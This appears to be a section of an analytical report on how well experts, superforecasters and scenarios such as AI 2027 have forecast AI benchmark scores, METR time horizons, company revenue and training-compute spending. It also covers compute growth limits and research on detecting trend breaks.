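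Even this group underestimated AI companies' revenue, forecasting a combined annualised $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but a more current one would have been about $6.4 billion. Applying the growth they expected to that figure would have given about $22 billion. Roughly half of the error, measured in ratios, therefore came from old data and the other half from faster growth than they expected.

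### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and sharply accelerate progress. *AI 2027* predicted a break towards faster growth, whereas most other forecasters were too cautious.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, a change that takes a year in the scenario takes about eighteen months in reality. The results varied a lot between predictions:

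- The authors expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best model reached 74.5%, and even at the end of the year the record was only about 81%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

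The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging all 15 individually gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors, who were grading their own predictions, preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. This produced the lower overall figure, which was less favourable to them.

The scenario was also not quite a forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. They wanted the story to be as plausible as possible while including a lot of detail, which makes a story less likely to come true exactly.

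Falling behind in 2025 is only weak evidence against the expected acceleration, because the scenario places most of it in 2027, after AI systems have taken over coding. Being on pace would also have been weak evidence, since an accelerating curve and a steady one can be almost identical in their first year.

More importantly, the forecasters concluded that they had overestimated how much AI was helping AI researchers in early 2025, and that the help at the end of the year was close to what they had originally assumed for the start. In the scenario, growing help of this kind causes the acceleration, so the lower estimate gave them a reason to expect the break later. They did lengthen their forecasts during 2025.

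### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now collects forecasts every month from experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and other fields. Not everyone takes part each time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey on AI in science, received answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

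In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the best AI score on the hardest problems in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a programming benchmark. Zheng and colleagues (2025) built it from programming competitions and keep adding new problems, so that models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

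This apparent leap of five years of progress in a few weeks comes from a very small test. It had 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the institute's post. The best earlier models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% equals about two problems. With so few problems, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate runs from about 15% to 58%.

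A model that can really solve 14% of such problems would still solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. If four equally good models took the test, the chance that at least one of them did so would be about 18%, assuming independent results. The forecast concerned the best score by any model, so each new model adds another chance of a high score by luck. The institute notes that future scores may be lower because the problems change, but the highest score so far will still count.

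Some panellists understood this problem. In a later survey, the institute asked when AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a respondent who warned that, "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Superforecasters gave a median date of 2028, earlier than the experts' 2030, but many of them doubted that the result would mean much. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it stands to gain from that doubt, but the statistical argument is sound.

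The LiveCodeBench miss is hard to attribute to a trend break because the Epoch Capabilities Index shows no new change of pace in late 2025. The experts probably expected too little progress, and the test's small size exaggerated their error. They also disagreed with each other, and a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

A forecast can be low even when the forecaster doesn't damp the trend. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024. After considering how new technologies usually spread and what might prove him wrong, he assumed it would double every year, which gave 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The median expert forecast for 2027 was much higher, at 7.3%,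 because the experts expected growth to speed up, while Mayland continued the exponential trend in full.

### The forecast of METR's 80% horizon

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

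These forecasts imply a doubling time:

doubling time = time available / log₂(forecast / starting value)

The median expert's forecast implies log₂(3.4 / 1.5) = 1.18 doublings in the 255 days from 20 April to the end of the year, or one every 216 days (about seven months). For comparison, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. The table also includes two of the trends for the 50% horizon that METR published in January.

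| Basis | Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert's forecast | 216 days | 3.4 hours |
| METR's trend from 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 hours |
| UK AI Security Institute's estimate | 4.2 months | 6.0 hours |
| METR's trend from 2024 | 89 days | 10.9 hours |

The experts' forecast is close to the long-run trend but far below the recent one. METR had published the faster trend three months before the survey, so the gap can be explained without a later acceleration. Some panellists may have relied on the longer history, some may have damped the recent trend without a particular reason, and others may have expected a slowdown. The table doesn't show which of these explanations applies.

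Their answers about a longer horizon imply a much sharper slowdown. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours takes 1.23 doublings. If that happens in 2030, each doubling would take 29 to 39 months, compared with about seven months in 2026. If it happens in 2028, as the median superforecaster's answer implies, each would take 10 to 20 months.

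The experts may not have intended to forecast such a large break. The two medians can come from different people, and someone who answers the questions separately may not notice what the answers imply together. Respondents may also have expected METR to run out of tasks long enough to measure an eight-hour horizon, so a date of 2030 might reflect the limits of the test as well as expectations about AI.

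On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record had doubled in 18 days, and a further 10% rise would bring it to the experts' forecast for the end of the year. AI itself may not have improved that quickly. METR says that its results may appear some time after a model's release and that it skips some models, so the published record can stay unchanged for months and then jump.

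Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of 421 in the survey for 2025, also underestimated METR's horizon. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she writes that by early March her mid-January forecast of the 50% horizon for 2026 already seemed clearly too conservative.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, now looks much too fast on the same measure. A central version of its original model, set to the scenario's pace, has the 80% horizon reaching about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026, which is about 35 times the panel's forecast. To get there from the Mythos result, the horizon would have to double every 45 days from May onwards. METR's current tasks are too short to confirm such a horizon.

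The measure itself is also open to some doubt. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates a doubling time of about 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1, but says in its full title that METR's 80% horizons are "an order of magnitude off". If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. The forecast question depends on METR's published figures, so the panel could predict those figures correctly and still be wrong about what the models can do.

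### Related questions and one-sided records

These forecasts cover fewer independent outcomes than questions. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' average probabilities and 1 in 500 based on the experts'. Both numbers are misleading because better language models improved all the results at once. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts.

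The tournament's four results are therefore closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. Whichever group expected faster AI progress in general was bound to do better on all four questions. The experts did, but this is weak evidence about whether they would also notice a slowdown sooner. MATH and MMLU also appeared in Steinhardt's contest, and SWE-bench Verified appeared in both *AI 2027* and the survey for 2025, so adding up the misses from different contests counts some surprises twice.

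The choice of benchmarks also affects whether forecasts look too low or too high. Researchers tend to ask about tests on which AI still does badly, because a test with scores near 100% leaves little to forecast. When the score is 7%, a forecast can be too low by up to 93 points, but it can be much too high only if forecasters expect a lot of progress. Companies also work hard to improve their results on well-known tests. In Steinhardt's contest, progress fell short of the forecasts on the benchmark that measured resistance to deliberately misleading images. A contest with more tests like this might have made forecasters look too optimistic.

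A benchmark may change during a forecasting contest. A major update to OSWorld in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, and about 10% use live data from the web. The rise from 24.5% to 72.6% was therefore measured on partly different tests. A forecasting question's rules can matter just as much. By August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run code had reached 84.3% on MATH, but the question excluded calculators, so this score didn't count.

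Most of the questions also ask for the best score by a given date, and a record can only rise. A forecast that is too low is proved wrong as soon as a model passes it, but nobody can be sure that a forecast is too high until the deadline. The LiveCodeBench forecast for 2030 failed within weeks. A forecast of 90% for 2030 may be just as wrong, but if it is too high, nobody will be sure for years. Similarly, the Olympiad question asked for a year, and it had an answer by 2025 only because AI had already succeeded.

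At any moment, the known errors will therefore include too many underestimates of progress. This doesn't explain the misses in Steinhardt's contest or on the tournament's 2024 questions, because those had fixed deadlines. But it is a reason to discount early claims that experts have been too cautious, and to score all the forecasts in a survey only once their deadlines have passed.

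## Expert forecasts of AI training compute

Before a very large training run, a company must find the money, order chips, secure electricity and often build a data centre. Outsiders hear about some of these steps long before the run starts, so they can sometimes predict a break in the training compute trend. Jumps in benchmark scores are much harder to predict because even developers learn a model's scores only after training it.

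### What compute growth consists of

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the compute of the largest training run from three factors:

training compute = hardware spending × computing speed per dollar × length of the run

Hardware spending, the purchase price of the whole cluster of chips, cables and servers, has grown about threefold a year. Training compute has grown 4.6-fold a year, so the other two factors together have contributed about 1.5-fold growth a year. The table splits this, for illustration only, into 1.28 for speed per dollar and 1.2 for run length.

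| What changes | Compute growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.6× | 5.4 months | 2,080× |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.8× | 6.2 months | 835× |
| Speed per dollar stops improving | 3.6× | 6.5 months | 605× |
| Spending grows 20% a year instead of threefold | 1.8× | 13.6 months | 21× |

A break in spending matters far more than a break in either of the other factors. Run length is the easiest factor to forecast, because its growth will have to stop. A three-month run that became 20% longer every year would last seven and a half months after five years, and developers don't want to wait that long for a result. Judging by the table, compute would still grow quickly if runs stopped getting longer.

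The formula leaves out the fraction of the chips' top speed that a run uses. In a 2020 report on how much compute a transformative AI system would need, Ajeya Cotra assumed this fraction was one-third. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that it had risen to about half by 2022. An improvement like this multiplies compute by 1.5 once, and a forecaster who mistook it for faster growth would overestimate compute in later years.

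### OpenAI's trend of 2018

In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used to train state-of-the-art models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) gives this estimate as background to a forecasting question. At that rate, compute grows about 11.5-fold a year. If the price of computing stayed the same, the cost of a state-of-the-art training run would rise from $1 million to about $200 billion in five years.

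The research group AI Impacts argued that such growth could last only a few more years. According to a summary by a team in the 2022 tournament, the largest run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies' total budgets. The argument required only a growth rate, a price and an idea of how much money companies had, not a theory of AI.

AI Impacts was right. It calculated that the largest experiment of 2021 would have had to cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion to stay on the trend, but Hadshar quotes its estimate that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, cost only $4.6 million. In 2022, researchers analysed a broader set of models and found a doubling time of about six months for 2012 to 2022.

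The six-month doubling time covers the full ten years, including the period when OpenAI estimated 3.4 months, so it is not the pace after a break. Ten years of six-month doublings make 20 doublings, and OpenAI's 300,000-fold growth already accounts for 18 of them. That would leave only two for the last five years, close to a standstill. The choice of models probably explains some of the gap between the estimates.

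Comparing two models gives a rough check. Cotra estimated that training AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 game-playing system, took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶. That is about twelve doublings in roughly six years, or one every six months. At OpenAI's pace, the largest training run of 2025 would have used about 600 times as much compute as Grok 4.

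A forecaster in 2018 could know from the budget argument that the trend had to break within a few years, but not how fast compute would grow after the break. Compute still grew about fourfold a year.

### The tournament's spending question

The 2022 tournament on existential risks, or XPT, asked forecasters how much would be spent on compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. About 31 superforecasters and 14 to 19 experts answered the questions relevant here. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, only five to seven of these experts specialised in AI. The others mostly studied existential risk in general or other dangers such as pandemics. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers know.

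The median forecast for 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. For 2030, Planned Obsolescence gives about $100–180 million across the two groups, with the superforecasters at the lower end. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' forecasts from 2024 to 2050 imply a doubling every 8.4 years, which puts their 2050 median at about $300 million.

Hadshar compared the growth in these forecasts with the inputs to a model by Epoch AI, which were based on past trends.

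| Source | Growth in spending per year | Type of range |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 6.4–11% | 90%, from forecasts for 2024 and 2050 |
| Experts | 5.7–19.5% | 90%, from forecasts for 2024 and 2050 |
| Epoch AI's model | 34–91.4% | 80%, from past growth |

The tournament didn't ask for growth rates, so Hadshar calculated the lower end of each range from the growth between the group's 5th percentiles for 2024 and 2050, and the upper end from the growth between its 95th percentiles. The superforecasters' 5th percentile rises from $10 million to about $50 million, and their 95th from $70 million to about $1 billion. A forecaster could also expect a low cost in 2024 and a high cost in 2050, which would mean faster growth than either end of the range. But even a rise from $10 million to $1 billion over those 26 years is only 19% a year, so the gap between the forecasts and Epoch AI's inputs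 doesn't depend on this method.

Comparing an average that runs to 2050 with recent growth is less fair, because growth has to slow at some point before then. If spending started at $60 million in 2023 and grew by 91.4% a year, it would reach about $2.5 quadrillion in 2050, more than twenty times what the world now produces in a year. A good forecast for 2050 should include the slowdown.

Epoch AI's range was lower than one measure of past growth. The researcher Ben Cottier estimated that the compute cost of final training runs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year between 2009 and 2022, roughly tripling every year. The tournament's forecasters expected much slower growth than even this cautious range.

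Epoch AI's model gave 2036 as the median year for transformative AI with its standard inputs. Hadshar defines transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The median moved to 2052 with the tournament experts' forecasts as inputs, and to 2065 with the superforecasters'. Spending growth made more difference than any other input. The forecasters would probably have rejected the model anyway, since in a later survey the superforecasters gave transformative AI only a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070.

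### The forecasters' reasons

The participants worked in teams, and each team wrote a summary of its discussion. According to the summaries Hadshar quotes, many participants started from the cost of current projects and applied a modest multiplier. Those with higher forecasts tended to follow Cotra, who had asked how much a large company could afford.

One team wrote that training costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years". It found that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program from 2017, and PaLM, Google's language model from 2022, had cost similar amounts to train. This was a fair summary of what developers had published, but they publish results well after a run ends, and some never publish them. Cotra had warned of this in 2020, when she guessed that the largest unreleased run was already two to eight times as large as AlphaStar's. According to Hadshar, the tournament's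 forecasters didn't raise this possibility, although the question also covered unreleased models.

**Budgets were tightening.** Another team pointed to cuts at Meta and Google and thought the days of easy money might be over. The downturn was real, and Cotra also became less confident in 2022 that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025. But the superforecasters' median for 2024 was only $35 million, less than 0.1% of the roughly $50–100 billion in cash that Cotra estimated each of these companies held. A company can cut thousands of jobs and still pay for a much larger training run if it thinks AI is important.

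In 2022 DeepMind found that developers had been making their language models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. One team concluded that models would become smaller and use less compute, and expected that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. The conclusion doesn't follow. Training compute depends on model size multiplied by the amount of data, so a smaller model trained on far more text can need just as much. The argument would have held only if developers had also been close to running out of text.

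Several participants expected better chips and algorithms to offset the cost of training larger models. This would happen if developers wanted a model of a fixed quality, but developers competing to have the best model have a reason to spend the savings on more training. Some teams mentioned this competition, but as an argument for forecasts higher than their own median.

**Other limits.** One team suggested that developers would combine several small models, so that no single experiment would have to be expensive. Some of its members wondered whether the recent spending had been "just researchers showing off". The team also noted that runs longer than a few months seemed unwise, which might limit spending on a single run. But a developer can also spend more on a run by using more chips, without running them longer.

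Most of these arguments are reasons that spending growth could slow, but few are reasons for it to slow at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. AI Impacts had put the limit of companies' budgets somewhere below $200 billion, a figure more than 600 times the superforecasters' median for 2050.

Discussion seems to have made the experts' forecasts worse. A reader's comment on the Planned Obsolescence post describes graphs in the tournament's report in which the experts started with forecasts far above the superforecasters' and then lowered them, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little.

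### Whether the forecasters extended a pause

The forecasters' numbers support only part of the explanation that they correctly saw the end of OpenAI's trend and then wrongly assumed that the pause after it would last. The next table shows the growth that the superforecasters' medians imply, using the team's figure of $10 million as the cost in October 2022, when the tournament closed.

| Period | Change in spending | Growth per year |
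|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to end of 2024 | $10 million to $35 million | 78% |
| End of 2024 to end of 2030 | $35 million to $100 million | 19% |
| End of 2030 to end of 2050 | $100 million to $300 million | 6% |

By this calculation, the superforecasters didn't expect the pause to continue until 2024. Growth of 78% a year is well inside Epoch AI's range. The superforecasters' forecast for 2024 was low mainly because they started from an old value. Hadshar's comparison includes estimates of $43 million and $50 million for GPT-4's training cost, and OpenAI had probably finished that run by August 2022. The superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was therefore already too low before the tournament closed. If they had known about GPT-4 and multiplied its $43 million cost by the same factor of 3.5, they would have forecast about $150 million.

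The forecasters could hardly have known the cost of an unreleased model, but they could have known that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, which made a run costing far more than $10 million quite likely. This kind of information is available for forecasting purchases but not test scores.

Old data also affected the tournament's forecasts of hardware prices. According to Hadshar, some forecasters unknowingly predicted that the lowest price of computing in 2024 would be higher than it was when they made their forecasts. By 2023 the best available price was already outside the superforecasters' 90% interval.

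The forecasts for 2030 and 2050 contain a different error. In these, the superforecasters did predict a trend break, with the growth rate falling from 78% to 19% and then to 6%. But spending had increased about ninefold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, in little more than two years. The pause in published costs had ended before the forecasters gave their final answers.

The $10 million starting value comes from one team, and other participants may have used a different one. Someone who thought the current cost was $25 million would have expected much less growth by 2024. The split between the effects of old data and an expected slowdown is therefore approximate, but forecast growth after 2024 is low with any reasonable starting value.

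### Later costs and the missing result

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the tournament questions with known answers doesn't include the question about spending in 2024. This may be because the answer is hard to establish, as developers rarely publish their costs. Under the question's rules, a panel of experts decides the answer if no authoritative source exists. Until there is an official result, the forecasts can be compared only with outside estimates.

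If the cost of the largest run grew from GPT-4's $43 million at the rates in Epoch AI's model, it reached between $85 million and $195 million by the end of 2024. Both groups' median forecasts are below this range, as is the superforecasters' 95th percentile of $70 million. Hadshar had already called the superforecasters' 2024 forecast inaccurate in 2023.

Grok 4 allows a rough test of the forecasts for 2030. Cotra estimated in 2022 that a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations in 2025. At that price, Grok 4's training compute would cost about $130 million. The superforecasters expected a dollar to buy 7 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2024, which would put the cost at about $710 million. Both estimates exceed the superforecasters' 2030 median of $100 million, more than five years early. Grok 4 may not have exceeded the experts' median of $180 million, since the lower estimate is below it.

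The same estimates don't clearly show that Cotra was right. She forecast in 2020 that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and in 2023 she repeated in Planned Obsolescence that it would probably pass this mark. If the largest run by then cost $200 million, her forecast was too high by a factor of five, and the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million, for a date one year earlier, was too low by a factor of nearly six. She argued for $1 billion partly because it fitted the spending growth in OpenAI's 2018 post, so she may have missed some of the slowdown that the tournament's forecasters noticed.

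Cotra estimated how much cash the leading companies had, how much they could borrow and what share of a project's budget would go on the final training run. This led her to expect spending to double every two years until 2040. The estimate may be wrong, but her approach still had an advantage after 2025, because readers can check each step and the limit on spending is based on what the companies can afford rather than on the latest published price.

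### Compute growth since the tournament

Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* finds that training compute has grown 4–5-fold a year since 2010 and projects similar growth ahead. According to Epoch AI, the first model estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. So the published data to 2025 show no lasting slowdown in compute like the one the tournament's forecasters expected in spending.

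The record for training compute can keep rising even when an individual developer uses less for a new model. OpenAI's GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier, but probably used less training compute. A forecaster who followed only OpenAI's main models would have seen a turning point in compute, although Grok 4 had set a new record for training compute across the field only weeks before GPT-5 came out. A developer can also use less compute for one training run because it has found a better use for its chips, such as reinforcement learning or running models for customers.

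Training compute for 2026 is much less clear because estimates are missing for leading closed models. The RAND Forecasting Initiative notes that developers often keep the exact amount of training compute secret. When nobody can estimate the largest runs, the highest publicly known figure stops rising even if actual training compute keeps growing. The 2022 forecasters faced a similar problem when they inferred from a lack of published spending that the money wasn't being spent.

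### How long the growth can last

Epoch AI expects that, if current trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much training compute as the leading models of 2025. Each training cluster would cost around $200 billion and need gigawatts of electricity. The $200 billion is a purchase price, so it isn't directly comparable with the tournament's figures. For example, a three-month run on a $10 billion cluster that is used for four years accounts for about $625 million of the purchase price.

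Google DeepMind, which has an obvious interest in the subject, commissioned the report. Epoch AI argues in it that growth can continue until 2030, and names three credible reasons why it might not follow the trend:

- Investors may lose confidence, or governments may regulate AI tightly.
- Chips or electricity may run short.
- AI may begin to automate a large part of research and development, which could change how developers build it.

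Epoch AI is less worried about data, which several tournament teams gave as their reason. It thinks public text, images, video and other material can support at least a few more years of growth. Developers can also use compute to generate training data for reasoning models.

Chip supply looks like a harder limit. In Epoch AI's figures, the total computing power of leading AI chips is growing 2.3-fold a year, while the compute of the largest training run is growing 4.6-fold. The largest run can outgrow supply for a while because it currently uses only about 2.5% of installed capacity while it is under way. But at these rates, training compute would grow 1,000-fold in four and a half years and installed capacity only about 42-fold, so a run of the same length would occupy nearly 60% of the world's leading AI chips.

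That is hard to imagine while several companies compete and also need chips to serve their customers. Runs twice as long would halve the share to 30%, which is still very high. Unless chip production speeds up, growth in training compute should therefore slow around 2030 or somewhat earlier. Faster progress in AI software wouldn't remove this limit. Even AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario with explosive AI progress, assumes baseline growth of 1.35-fold a year in chip efficiency and 1.65-fold in chip production, or about 2.2-fold combined.

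Epoch AI's own projections include a later break. In its median scenario from May 2025, investment grows on trend until the largest cluster costs $200 billion in 2030, then grows by only 20% a year because power and chip manufacturing can't keep up. In a conservative scenario, disappointing results stop the growth once companies have finished the clusters they are building, and the largest cluster costs $30 billion in 2030. In an aggressive scenario, it costs $1 trillion. Epoch AI first assumed higher investment in the median and aggressive scenarios, but reduced it because all the training runs together would have needed an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030.

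Thirteen members of Epoch AI's staff also forecast investment in the largest training run of 2028, and their average was close to the median scenario. These experts didn't expect a break in the near future. Because they are colleagues who share data and ways of thinking, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between thirteen independent forecasters would be.

The tournament's forecasters and Epoch AI both expected growth to slow. Only Epoch AI tied the slowdown to quantities such as power and chip production, which let it estimate roughly when the slowdown would happen. That date could be wrong, but outsiders can update it when factories or power stations open earlier or later than planned.

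### Data-centre capacity

Data centres are another indicator of future compute supply. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about the world's hyperscale data centres, which it defined, following the IEA, as sites with 100 megawatts of capacity. These sites had a total capacity of 36 gigawatts in 2024.

| Forecast for the end of 2030 | Capacity | Growth per year from 2024 |
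|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 92 GW | 17% |
| Median superforecaster | 86 GW | 16% |
| Public | 83 GW | 15% |
| IEA projections | 62–108 GW | 10–20% |

All three groups' forecasts are close to the middle of the IEA's range, and the difference between experts and superforecasters isn't statistically significant. The groups may agree because the forecast is easy, since many of the sites for 2030 are already planned. But panellists may also have looked up the official projection and stayed near it. If so, an error in the projection would affect all three groups' forecasts. The IEA's record on solar power is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

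The forecast of 17% annual growth for hyperscale data centres is compatible with the forecast of 4.6-fold growth in training compute. Hyperscale data centres also handle web searches, video and ordinary business software. Newer chips do more computing per watt, and the largest training run uses only a small share of the total power. Epoch AI expects the power needs of frontier AI to grow about 2.1-fold a year. If the largest run in 2030 needed a few gigawatts, that would be only a few per cent of the 92 gigawatts the experts forecast.

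The panel's answers are therefore weak evidence about whether experts expect a break in training compute. They would be more informative if the same people had also forecast the power of the largest AI cluster and the compute of the largest training run. An evaluator could then see whether someone who expects data centres to grow steadily also expects developers to stop building larger models.

### Observations that would reveal a break

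The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ operations before 1 June 2027. That is only twice Grok 4's estimated compute, so if compute grew 4.6-fold a year, a developer should have reached it within about five and a half months of Grok 4's release. A "yes" would therefore be weak evidence that the trend had continued, and a higher threshold would test it better.

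| Largest run by June 2027 | Growth per year since Grok 4 |
|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 1.4× |
| 3 × 10²⁷ operations | 2.6× |
| 10²⁸ operations | 4.9× |

If the largest training run is still below 10²⁷ operations in June 2027, compute will have grown by less than 44% a year, which would be strong evidence of a break. A record near 3 × 10²⁷ would suggest a slowdown, but a smaller one than the table implies if Epoch AI has overestimated Grok 4's compute. If Grok 4 used half the estimated amount, growth would have been 3.7-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold. As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single record isn't enough to establish a new rate.

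They should also check whether a "no" means that nobody trained such a model or that nobody could estimate its compute. The question relies on developers' statements first and Epoch AI's estimates second, and both may be missing for a secretive company.

Purchases should give an earlier signal. If developers cancel clusters or postpone chip orders for lack of money, spending is slowing, and the first table in this section suggests a large effect on compute. Delays in connecting new sites to the grid would instead point to a power shortage. That effect may be temporary, since a developer who has already bought the chips can start the run when the site gets power.

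If the clusters open on time but the record for compute used in a single training run doesn't rise, the most likely reason is that developers are using the chips for something else. In that case, training compute would have departed from its trend while total AI compute stayed on its own. GPT-5 is evidence that such a break need not slow AI capabilities.

Even forecasters who follow these signs remain very uncertain. In Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, the middle half of the forecasts for one future date ranged from about 1 million to 44 million petaFLOPS-days. At 4.6-fold growth a year, compute would take two and a half years to grow from the lower value to the higher. A sharp slowdown could therefore last more than a year without taking the compute record outside that range.

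## Ways to elicit and combine judgements about a break

The obvious remedy for system neglect is practice. Participants in Massey and Wu's coloured-ball experiments had little chance to get used to any set of conditions, because the conditions changed after every sequence. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) assigned 240 students to 12 environments with the same combinations of transition probability and diagnosticity as in Massey and Wu's first experiment. Each student stayed in one environment for 20 sequences of ten balls and learned after each sequence whether and when the computer had switched bins.

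The students earned $11.05 on average. Following Bayes' rule would have earned them $12.95, and always answering 50% would have earned $8.00. They earned more in the last four sequences than in the first four, but the gap between their earnings and those under Bayes' rule didn't shrink reliably over the whole experiment. It shrank significantly in only three environments, which had the most precise signals, with bins split 90/10, and transition probabilities of 2%, 5% or 10%. System neglect also persisted. In the last four sequences, 40 of 48 comparisons between environments went in the direction it predicts.

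Li and colleagues explain the differences by how well a lesson from one sequence carries over to the next. They modelled each student as moving the probability by one fixed amount after a blue ball and another after a red one. For any sequence, they could then find the amounts that would have earned the most and try them on the other sequences. In one example from a stable environment with precise signals, the best amounts for one sequence earned 48 to 80 cents on the others. In an example with noisier signals and more frequent switches, the results ranged from a loss of 64 cents to a gain of 77. On average, students improved more where lessons carried over, but the second example comes from the one environment where earnings, before being compared with Bayes' rule, rose significantly.

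AI forecasters probably get the less helpful kind of feedback, and they get it much later than the students did. A forecaster who learned from the MATH surprise in 2022 to expect larger jumps would have been misled when forecasting FrontierMath scores just after o3's result.

Li and colleagues suggest that a firm could avoid false alarms by waiting before it reacts to a sign of change. The forecast error that builds up during the wait depends on the pace of growth. If a quantity has been doubling every four months and slows to every eight, a forecaster who waits four months to be sure will have a forecast that is too high by a factor of 1.4.

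### Feedback on one series at a time

Petropoulos, Goodwin and Fildes (2016), in *Using a rolling training approach to improve judgmental extrapolations*, tested a more concentrated kind of practice on 105 engineering students taking a forecasting course in Athens. The students forecast 16 real quarterly series from graphs. For half the series, they saw six years of data and forecast the seventh. For the other half, they saw three years and forecast the fourth, then saw the actual values and a bar chart of their errors. They repeated this for the fifth and sixth years before forecasting the seventh.

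This rolling feedback lowered the error in the final year by 3.8%. The reduction was 4.9% among students whose charts showed whether each forecast was too high or too low, and 3.9%, which was not statistically significant, among those whose charts showed only the size of each error. Forecasters can't tell which way to adjust from the size of an error alone. The students also spent more rounds on the series with feedback, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attention.

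These gains are small, since an average error of 10 units would fall to about 9.6. Half of the series with a trend or seasonal pattern had shown no significant sign of it in the first two years, and these series are more relevant to trend breaks. Rolling feedback seemed not to suit series in which a seasonal pattern was still developing. Feedback on past errors can teach people about a pattern that continues, but it may hinder them when the pattern changes.

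The students who rated themselves as more expert made larger errors, which is a reason not to weight AI experts by how expert they say they are.

### Adding a statistical forecast

Forecasters may also do better if they see a statistical forecast before they answer. *Forecasting from time series subject to sporadic perturbations* (De Baets and Harvey, 2018) tested this on series with occasional sales promotions. People's forecasts were too low for promotional periods and too high for normal ones. Seeing a crude statistical forecast that ignored the promotions made their forecasts more accurate, but only by making them less scattered, and both biases remained.

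For example, suppose sales during a promotion will be 150, and people's forecasts run from 100 to 170, with an average of 135. If seeing a crude forecast narrows their range to 120–150, the typical error falls, but the average is still 15 too low.

In a second experiment, De Baets and Harvey gave people optimal forecasts that fully accounted for the promotions. The biases almost disappeared, and the random error fell by 20%. So the support corrected a bias only when it contained the information people were handling badly. If this carries over to AI, a trend line can't help experts anticipate a break that isn't in the line. It might reduce trend damping, since the line contains the growth that people tend to leave out, but the promotion experiments didn't test that.

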